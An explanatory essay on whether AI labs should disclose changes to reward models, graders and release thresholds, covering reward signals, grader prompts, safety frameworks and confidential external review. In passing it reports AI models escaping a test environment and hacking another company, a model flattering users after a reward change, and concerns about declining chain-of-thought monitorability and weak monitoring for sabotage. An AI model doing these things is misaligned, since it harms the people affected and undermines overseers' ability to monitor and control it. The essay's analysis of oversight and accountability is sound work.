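# Should AI labs disclose changes to reward models, graders and release thresholds?

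## Reward models, graders and release thresholds, and how they change

AI labs score their models both during training and before release. Scores during training determine which of the model's answers training reinforces. Scores on pre-release tests help the lab judge whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each lab writes its own rules about what those test results mean for release. Labs revise the scores, tests and rules from one model to the next, but they announce only some of these changes. People disagree about whether labs should have to disclose these changes, and whether to everyone or only to regulators and auditors.

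### How a reward signal shapes a model

A language model starts as a program that continues text. Labs turn it into an assistant in a later stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, is one of the plainer public accounts of that stage. Staff first train the model on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. If polite answers score higher, the model becomes more polite over many rounds without anyone programming it to be, and any other trait that tends to accompany high scores also becomes more common.

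A reward signal is any score that feeds this loop. Some signals come from programs, which can check whether code runs or whether a sum is right. Others come from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Helpfulness and tone are harder, because no program can check them and people are too slow to rate every response. For these, labs train a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's outputs. In the classic recipe, people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices:

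P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores two points higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. Two reward models that a lab trained separately therefore have no common zero point, and a rise in average reward after the lab switches from one to the other may be meaningless.

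Labs usually combine several signals into one reward. The simplest way is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each weight w sets how much its signal counts. If a lab raises the weight on user approval, an agreeable wrong answer can outscore an unwelcome correct one, even if no individual score changes. OpenAI acknowledged that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. It listed what it tries to reward (correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answer) but gave no weights. Such changes are routine. In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately, then merged them into a single model.

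### How a grader scores a test

A grader is a model, a program or a person that scores outputs against stated criteria. Labs use graders in training, where the scores become reward signals, and in testing, where people use the scores only as information about the model. Changing a grader used in testing therefore changes the model's score but not the model itself, whereas changing one used in training produces a different model.

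Some grading is nearly mechanical, such as when a short program compares a model's multiple-choice answers with the answer key. Open-ended work needs judgment, and many tests mix the two. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, in which a model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in biology. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results that the model has not seen, and grades the novelty of the approach separately. A program can measure accuracy by comparing numbers, but novelty is a matter of opinion, so whoever or whatever grades it needs instructions about what counts as new.

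When the grader is a language model, those instructions are written in a grader prompt, and small choices in it can change the result. Suppose the task is to write a laboratory procedure and the model gets eleven steps right and one wrong. The prompt may call for full credit, partial credit or none. It may require the grader to ignore an error that a competent student would notice, or to fail the whole procedure because of it.

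A model's test score depends on the tasks and the conditions under which the model attempts them, as well as on the grader. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to testing dangerous abilities at the model's highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Weaker conditions lower the score without making the model safer. In an October 2024 self-review, still posted on its web page of safety policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

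### From test results to a release decision

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on severe risks. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed twelve companies that have one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or reconsider release. All twelve describe how they will update their frameworks.

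OpenAI's procedure shows how a lab can use test scores to make decisions. It tracks three areas of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and defines two thresholds for each in words, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches High if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance. A score at that level suggests that the model may have reached High or Critical.

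Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as work with outside experts. If the model has crossed it, a second report describes the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and the risk that would remain. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising this framework, so details of the 2025 version may become outdated.

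The release threshold, at the end of this chain, is the full condition for release. It covers which capability thresholds the model has reached, which safeguards those require, and how much remaining risk the lab will accept, and it is rarely a single number. OpenAI writes that its finding on a capability threshold also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. It applied that kind of judgment to its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had run further evaluations and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which called for stronger safeguards.

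Anthropic faced a closer decision the same day. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. In a case this close, a modest change in how a lab interprets the tests could plausibly change the outcome.

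### Three ways a criterion can change

The most visible changes are edits to the written rule, such as when a lab raises a threshold, drops a category of risk or rewords a required safeguard. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log, a dated list that gives the old rule, the new rule and the reason for each change. Four of the seven revisions on its updates page in May 2026 also had a redline, a copy that marks every difference from the previous version.

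A lab can also change what a rule requires by reinterpreting it, without changing the wording. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, is explicitly responsible for judgment calls on interpretation. One version of the policy set a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either that AI abilities overall were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. These are different conditions, since doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the resulting progress. Anthropic settled the meaning by editing the policy. If it had switched from one reading to the other without an edit, the threshold would have changed, but a comparison of the policy's text before and after would have shown no difference.

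Under its existing rules, OpenAI can lower its own requirements without amending the text if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Doing so must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's. The rules also require OpenAI to acknowledge the change publicly.

The last kind of change replaces the tasks, testing conditions or grader used to measure compliance. Anthropic reported such a change in its 2024 self-review. It had swapped the placeholder tasks named in its policy for a different test of how well a model works on its own, and it conceded that one reading of the policy would have required a formal update first. It believed the new test was stronger, which may well be right. The same month, it stopped tying its thresholds to tests fixed in advance. According to the change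 log in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it did so because predefined tests can miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The current policy does not specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so Anthropic can replace one without editing the policy. An outsider would have to find the replacement by comparing the test descriptions in successive reports.

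All three kinds of change also occur in training. The written rule is then a behaviour specification, a public document describing how the lab wants its models to act. The reward model is part of the instrument that scores outputs against it. A lab can replace the reward model and get an assistant with noticeably different habits without changing the specification.

### An invented example: one model, two graders

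The lab and all the numbers in this example are invented. The lab gives each new model 100 dangerous tasks and counts the ones the lab's grader marks as successes, so a higher score means a more dangerous model. Under the lab's rule, a model that scores 50 or more needs extra safeguards before release. The previous model scored 47, and the lab released it without the extra safeguards.

The old grader marks 56 of the new model's 100 answers as successes. The lab has just adopted a stricter grader, which marks 48 of the same answers as successes. This puts the model below the threshold instead of above it, though neither its abilities nor the rule has changed. If the lab publishes only the new figure, a reader who compares the two reports sees 47 in the first and 48 in the second, and concludes that the models are about equally dangerous.

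Re-scoring the previous model shows otherwise. Say the lab runs the new grader over that model's stored answers and gets 39.

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 47 | 39 |
| New model | 56 | 48 |

The new model scores nine points higher than the old one under either grader. The published rise is only one point because the stricter grader gives scores eight points lower. If the gap is also eight points near the threshold, a score of 50 on the old scale corresponds to about 42 on the new one, and the new model is well above that.

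None of this proves that the lab did anything wrong. The old grader may have been too lenient, accepting procedures with an error that would have made them fail in a real laboratory. Then 48 is the better count, and if the lab always meant the threshold to be half the tasks done properly, the model falls short of it. Or the new grader may reject sound answers because their layout is unusual. To find out, someone has to read the answers that the two graders scored differently. There may be more than eight of these, since a new grader could fail eleven answers that the old one passed and pass three that it failed, for the same net change.

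Scores also vary by chance. If the 100 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the lab might have set, and successes are independent, a score near 50 has a standard error of about five points. A score of 48 would therefore be weak evidence that a model belongs below the threshold, whichever grader produced it. Sampling error does not explain the eight-point gap between the graders, because both scored the same answers.

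The lab could also have cleared the same model by raising the threshold from 50 to 60, or by no longer counting successes where the model needed a hint. If it had raised the threshold, anyone could see the score of 56 and both thresholds, whereas a reader sees only a 48 after the change of grader. Any of these changes would be material, meaning that it could alter a release decision or how a reader interprets a result.

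### What labs publish and what they keep back

The large labs now publish a good deal about their rules and their results. Besides safety frameworks, they publish system cards, which are released with a model and describe its tests. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes, among other topics, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, medical advice, deception, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both OpenAI and Anthropic publish a behaviour specification, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec and Anthropic its constitution. In May, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on how its practices match new legal requirements. Anthropic also publishes a periodic report on the risks of its models as a group, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how its thresholds have changed since the previous report.

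System cards can have change logs too. In the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic lists mislabelled figures, standardised spelling and a corrected setting for one test. Most of these entries correct the report, and readers cannot learn from them whether Anthropic used the same graders as last time.

Labs usually don't publish their reward models, their grader prompts or the weight of each reward signal. The Astra card's chapter on data and training is less than two pages long, while its chapter on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning takes up more than 25. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, *Behold Mythos!*, in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, listed the models' size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The labs' frameworks allow this. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual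 property or safety. Anthropic may remove technical details of its training methods from a risk report, although since July 2026 it has had to disclose that a redaction exists.

A lab that describes its training in general terms may still leave out what changed. In its 2025 account of the ChatGPT update, OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had not included enough information about the changes.

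## The case for a public record of changes

Most calls for a public record come from people who compare old and new versions of labs' documents and object to the changes. Anthropic, whose own revisions have drawn some of this criticism, makes part of the same argument.

### Who makes the case

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a site called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher presents the group's view that these edits matter because companies write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance, while any company that slows down loses ground to competitors. When a commitment conflicts with shipping a model, the commitment tends to give way, which Gallagher does not attribute to negligence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy,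 wrote that an earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

The group wants more than publication. Gallagher also calls for outside bodies to write the standards and check compliance. In a press release, The Midas Project (2025) objected to companies profiting from the good name that a safety promise brings while failing to keep the promise.

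Gallagher takes the line that AI companies should not grade their own homework from Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, Adler wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that he was still glad to see the update, which OpenAI was not strictly obliged to make. That October, in a New York Times essay that DT Next ran as *Moral hazard*, he argued that OpenAI should publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly. He wrote that "even the most well-intentioned companies need public pressure to stay honest" and that such reports "force accountability and allow the public to track progress".

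In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) extend the complaint from safety rules to pass marks. They write that the organisations that build the models "are also deciding what counts as passing", and that the public sees only what those organisations choose to disclose.

*Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reported on 22 December that Anthropic was the first major tech company to say how it would comply with California's new AI safety law. In the accompanying statement, Anthropic argued that responsible labs already followed the practices the law required, and that making them mandatory meant labs could not abandon them "quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". It proposed a similar federal law, under which labs would publish a safety framework, issue system cards, and update a card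 if they substantially modified the model. None of the requirements it listed would make a lab disclose whether it had changed its graders or reward models.

### What a lab would have to record

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) makes the most precise proposal for safety frameworks: a lab should list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters, for instance, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it binds the lab, even if the change would not alter a release decision. In eight revisions that companies explained at least in part, a reader of the explanation could not have identified 64% of the material changes. That figure falls to 30% if a change counts as disclosed when the explanation names only its general area. The explanations left 70% of weakened commitments unidentified, compared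 with 52% of strengthened ones. Language models did much of the coding and no person other than Zhu checked it independently, so the exact percentages deserve less confidence than the general pattern.

Other proposals cover graders and thresholds. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks labs to name any automated grader, describe how they modified it and say how they validated it. For full credit, a lab must also say whether it had fixed in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party, which results would change its conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks testers to register their thresholds and decision rules publicly before a run and to document any departures from them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that labs do this before they decide on deployment, which "prevents post-hoc reframing and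 establishes a public record". *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls such pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

The main proposal for documenting reward signals is older than ChatGPT. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a document that developers would keep updating for as long as a system is in use. The developer states which measures go into the reward, how it scaled several of them into one, and whether it has measured them consistently over time. It also names events that would trigger an update and keeps a change log with the date and reason for each revision. A lab could provide most of this information without releasing a reward model. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 with help from its designers. If OpenAI had kept such a report for GPT-4o, it would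 have needed an entry for each of the five major updates in the model's first year. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) adds that such a record would help regulators give more specific guidance.

These proposals rest on four arguments, which depend on different facts and could fail separately.

### Results that nobody can compare

1. Readers use changes in a lab's scores to judge whether its models are becoming safer or more dangerous.
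2. A score depends on the grader, the tasks and the testing conditions as well as on the model.
3. Labs change graders, tasks and conditions between models.
4. So readers who do not know about those changes cannot tell what a change in the score means.

In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI warned that "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time", so readers should generally not compare its latest results with scores in earlier system cards. It supplied comparison scores for some earlier models in the same table, which helps readers compare those models with the new ones. For the other models, readers know that the old scores may not be comparable, but not which changes affected them or by how much.

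The same problem would affect the reports Adler wants. When OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, he objected that they lacked historical comparisons. OpenAI had cautioned that the estimates might change materially as it refined its categories and methods. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not detailing how it had identified the conversations and for not committing to regular updates. Even quarterly figures would be hard to read as a trend if the definition of a worrying conversation changed every quarter, so Adler's proposal needs a change log to work.

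A change in scoring method can alter the conclusion a reader draws from a safety evaluation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* studied whether the software that lets a model use tools or work in steps affects its safety scores, and found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse its direction. The paper does not show how often this problem is serious in labs' own reports. Labs could find out by running old and new graders over the same stored answers.

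### Changes made as a model is about to fail

1. A lab whose model is about to fail a rule has a reason to weaken the rule just then.
2. A lab that weakens a rule because it has learned something new has less reason to do it at that particular moment.
3. So a weakening at that moment is evidence that the lab acted for convenience.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made this argument about Anthropic in May 2025. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the company had narrowed a security requirement that the new model triggered. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a thread of forum posts begun the year before, he wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. He asked why Anthropic would change the requirement if its security already met it. He thought the timing was "quite suggestive" that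 Anthropic had been out of compliance with its own policy. He also offered innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up.

Greenblatt found the edit because Anthropic publishes its revisions with the differences marked, and he thanked the company for doing so. But he could not tell when its staff had concluded that the model needed the stricter security, or why the change came so late. A log that dates only the edit therefore leaves out information that the case for a public record depends on.

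Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher, challenged the second premise in reply. A company that does not understand a risk early on may learn a lot as the critical moment approaches, and could reasonably decide that a lower bar is enough. Honest revisions would then also cluster near release.

How suspicious a reader should be of a weakening just before a release depends on how often honest weakenings also come then. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reader starts by assuming a 20% chance that any given weakening was made for convenience, and that 60% of weakenings made for convenience come in the last two weeks before a release. If only 10% of honest weakenings come in those two weeks, the reader should raise the 20% to 60% for a weakening made then. If 40% of honest ones do, the reader should raise it only to about 27%. Nobody knows the real figures, and estimating them would take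 dated records from several labs.

Greenblatt answered that policies are useful largely because people can comment on them in advance and press for better ones. If a policy changes at the last minute, outsiders may not have time to work out what the change means and react. He did not want to ban such changes, since a reasonable company might sometimes need to weaken a policy just as it applies, but he thought people should regard that as somewhat bad by default, particularly without a good explanation.

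Cotton-Barratt was sympathetic and suggested that safety policies could set a period for public comment before a change takes effect. He thought even a short one might help. In its 2024 policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic promised to publish changes "before any changes take effect" but set no minimum notice, and its current policy allows publication on the day a change takes effect. A comment period would require advance notice. OpenAI came closer to giving this in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it announced that it was rewriting its framework before the work was finished, soon after its warning about Astra's hacking ability. The timing was awkward by Greenblatt's standard, but people had a chance to object before the new rules existed.

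### Whether having to explain a change prevents bad ones

1. A weakening that a lab makes for convenience is harder to defend in public than one it makes for good reasons.
2. Labs care enough about criticism from customers, staff and legislators to give up some changes that they cannot defend.
3. So labs that must explain their changes will make fewer bad ones.

Both premises are empirical, and the second is weaker. The best recent test concerns a property of a model, namely how well people can monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) for signs of bad behaviour. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want labs to report regularly on how well this monitoring works, partly because a decline would then damage the labs' reputations. They also think shared reporting would ease a coordination problem, since each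 lab may hesitate to pay to keep its models' reasoning readable unless it knows that competitors are doing the same.

OpenAI then disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Critics noticed, and a US senator pressed the company for answers, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. The case is evidence against the claim that embarrassment will stop a lab from releasing a valuable model that is ready to ship. Reputational pressure may still deter some changes, but outsiders never see the changes that a lab considered and dropped.

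Zhu's figures allow a second, weaker test. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. Zhu found that companies' explanations omitted 60% of material changes in three revisions before that date and 67% in five revisions after it. With so few revisions, the difference means little, and a duty to give reasons differs from a duty to list every change. Still, there is no sign yet that the requirement has made companies more forthcoming. Medicine has had a comparable duty for much longer, through public registries of clinical trials.

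### Errors that outsiders catch

1. Labs make mistakes in their tests and in applying their own rules, and miss some of them.
2. Some outsiders have the skill and motivation to find those mistakes, if they have the details.
3. Labs correct at least some of the mistakes that outsiders report.
4. So publishing the details leads to fewer uncorrected mistakes.

xAI's framework shows how an exact published rule helps. It barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, xAI released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. The company answered that the rule did not apply to a model for coding. Outsiders could dispute that only because xAI had published both the pass mark and the score. The case is less encouraging for the third premise, since xAI defended the release.

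*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) offers a good example of a record that would help outside checkers. The researchers registered forecasts of how GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in real use, then filed an updated set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found an error in some of their estimates. The paper reports the original, updated and corrected results under a common scoring method, and warns readers not to treat one statistically significant result as confirmation, because the team made the correction after seeing the data. The researchers caught this error themselves, but without the dates nobody else could have known to discount the result.

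### Who would read it

Most people will never read a note about a revised grader prompt, but they can benefit if a few specialists do. After Anthropic overhauled its policy in February 2026, a journalist pointed out in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had dropped its promise to pause development, and researchers compared the old and new commitments in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies, largely from public documents. The reviewers accused four labs of "moving the goalposts" on earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Software can also do some of the reading. Open Terms Archive checks 56 sets of terms from 12 AI services for changes twice a day.

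Rival labs can use disclosures too. After OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Freedman and Hadfield report that it found three undetected break-ins that its own models had carried out months earlier.

Researchers can also find some changes without help from the labs. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked which of more than 400 social issues models would refuse to discuss, and detected policy changes that the companies had not announced. This method works when a change alters how a public model behaves. If a lab replaces the grader for an internal weapons test, the model's answers stay the same, so outside monitoring would not detect the change.

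The supply of expert readers is a more serious limit. Greenblatt wrote that criticism like his was "quite time consuming and costly", and that for this reason he had never made some of his concerns about AI companies public. A list of changes would reduce this work, because critics would no longer have to find each change before assessing it.

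## The case for telling regulators and auditors but not the public

A public record contains only what a lab is willing to publish. The lab could instead show nearly everything to a few readers, such as regulators, who have legal power over the lab, or auditors, outside organisations that examine the lab's evidence and report on it.

### What a confidential reader can check

In the invented example, a lab's stricter grader cut a new model's score from 56 to 48. A public log could report the change and both scores. An auditor could also read the grader's prompt and the answers that the two graders scored differently, and judge whether the new grader was right to fail them. If the tasks involve making a pathogen, those answers are dangerous, and so is a prompt that spells out what a correct procedure contains, so no sensible rule would require the lab to publish them. For the graders that matter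 most, only someone bound to secrecy can see the evidence needed to settle whether a change was an improvement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) extends the argument to commercial secrets. The company writes that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot share everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab host such evaluators and have them help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Evaluators who assess training could ask to see a reward model, which a lab is very unlikely to publish.

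Preparing for an outside reader can also expose gaps in a lab's own checks. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found through an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have found the fourth break-in that month.

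### How external review works at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its policy allows it to redact the public version for reasons that include meeting legal obligations, protecting intellectual property or someone's privacy, and keeping dangerous information from circulating. External reviewers see almost all of the redacted material. Anthropic may withhold a passage from them only if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights, not merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak.

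Reviewers receive the report within a week of Anthropic's board receiving it, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, and explain any disagreement with its main claims. They also judge the redactions, including whether anything missing from the public version matters to those disagreements. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review.

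Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic's leadership decides whether the first condition holds. Its leadership, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, can each determine that the second holds. GovAI's researchers called these conditions narrow and objected that Anthropic still judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review at any time. Anthropic has gone further than its rules demand. It shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) several months before the current rules existed.

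Under the formal process, reviewers receive a report and can expect some answers to follow-up questions, but the policy does not entitle them to the graders, the reward models or the raw test answers. If staff replaced a grader and left that out of the report, a reviewer could easily miss it. Anthropic also does not issue a risk report with each new model, so reviewers might not learn of a change that affected one release until months later.

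Employees are a second group of confidential readers, and in July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number it must include. Its policy had required it to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Since 8 July, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest of that group a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information material to the risk assessment is so sensitive that it merits "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. Anthropic may well share the full reports with more than 200 people. But it employs thousands, and it relies on those who see the full report to object if the public version hides too much. If fewer employees can compare the full and public versions, this check depends more on the outside reviewer.

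### METR's October 2026 review

On 20 October METR published a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report, meaning here the danger that a model the company relies on might sabotage its work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

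Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely given how it had trained and tested them, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

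The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of what models do inside the company, mostly by reviewing logs afterwards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public does not know what the examples were or how much they changed METR's estimate.

Someone who had read only the public report could therefore have reached the same verdict as METR while trusting the monitoring too much. That error would become more serious as models become more capable, because the case for safety then has to rely less on their limitations and more on monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic could have withheld the same examples from a public change log, so the log would probably not have corrected the error.

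The episode is strong evidence for giving outsiders confidential access, but weaker evidence for keeping information from the public. Without METR's published view, people would not have learned that the monitoring looked worse from inside. If Anthropic had used its veto, the more flattering public account would have gone uncorrected.

### A public verdict on private evidence

METR published its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 5 November 2026. The evaluators, who had seen the private report and extensive internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

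*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which differed on the pace of its research. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in pace.

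Anthropic was franker about its uncertainty in the document that fewer people would read. This is some evidence that confidentiality encourages candour, though from a single case. But it also meant the public got a firmer answer than the company had given itself, on a question where a small difference could change the outcome.

METR published a longer study of Anthropic's pace the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer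 to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check whether METR weighed it well. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion is most valuable in such cases. Anthropic's rules for external review do not guarantee a second opinion, because the company may split a report among reviewers and show each section to only one.

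Evaluators can at least tell readers whether their conclusions depend heavily on evidence the public cannot see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A lab can allow such a statement without revealing any secrets. An auditor could similarly certify that a lab had disclosed every material change in its graders to the auditor, and that none of the changes the auditor could not describe publicly had determined whether a model was released.

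### Who checks the auditor

Confidential review asks the public to trust the auditor instead of the lab, and some critics think METR has not earned that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) says it is not, and argues that METR could not meet the independence rules that bind financial auditors. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Anthropic's own policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who have a family or romantic relationship or share a home with anyone there, but it apparently allows close friends.

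METR's funding is harder to assess. METR takes no payment from labs but accepts free use of their models. SE Gyges traces some of its funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the group from which METR split off, and later a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly cut the tie and that there is no proof the RAND money was meant for METR from the start. METR's dependence on access seems a more serious problem. It cannot do this kind of work unless labs let it in, and Anthropic can end the arrangement, so an auditor has a reason to be gentle even if it takes no money.

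METR's published reviews are the best reply. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also published an updated review when it expected Anthropic to revise the report, but advised readers to rely on the original.

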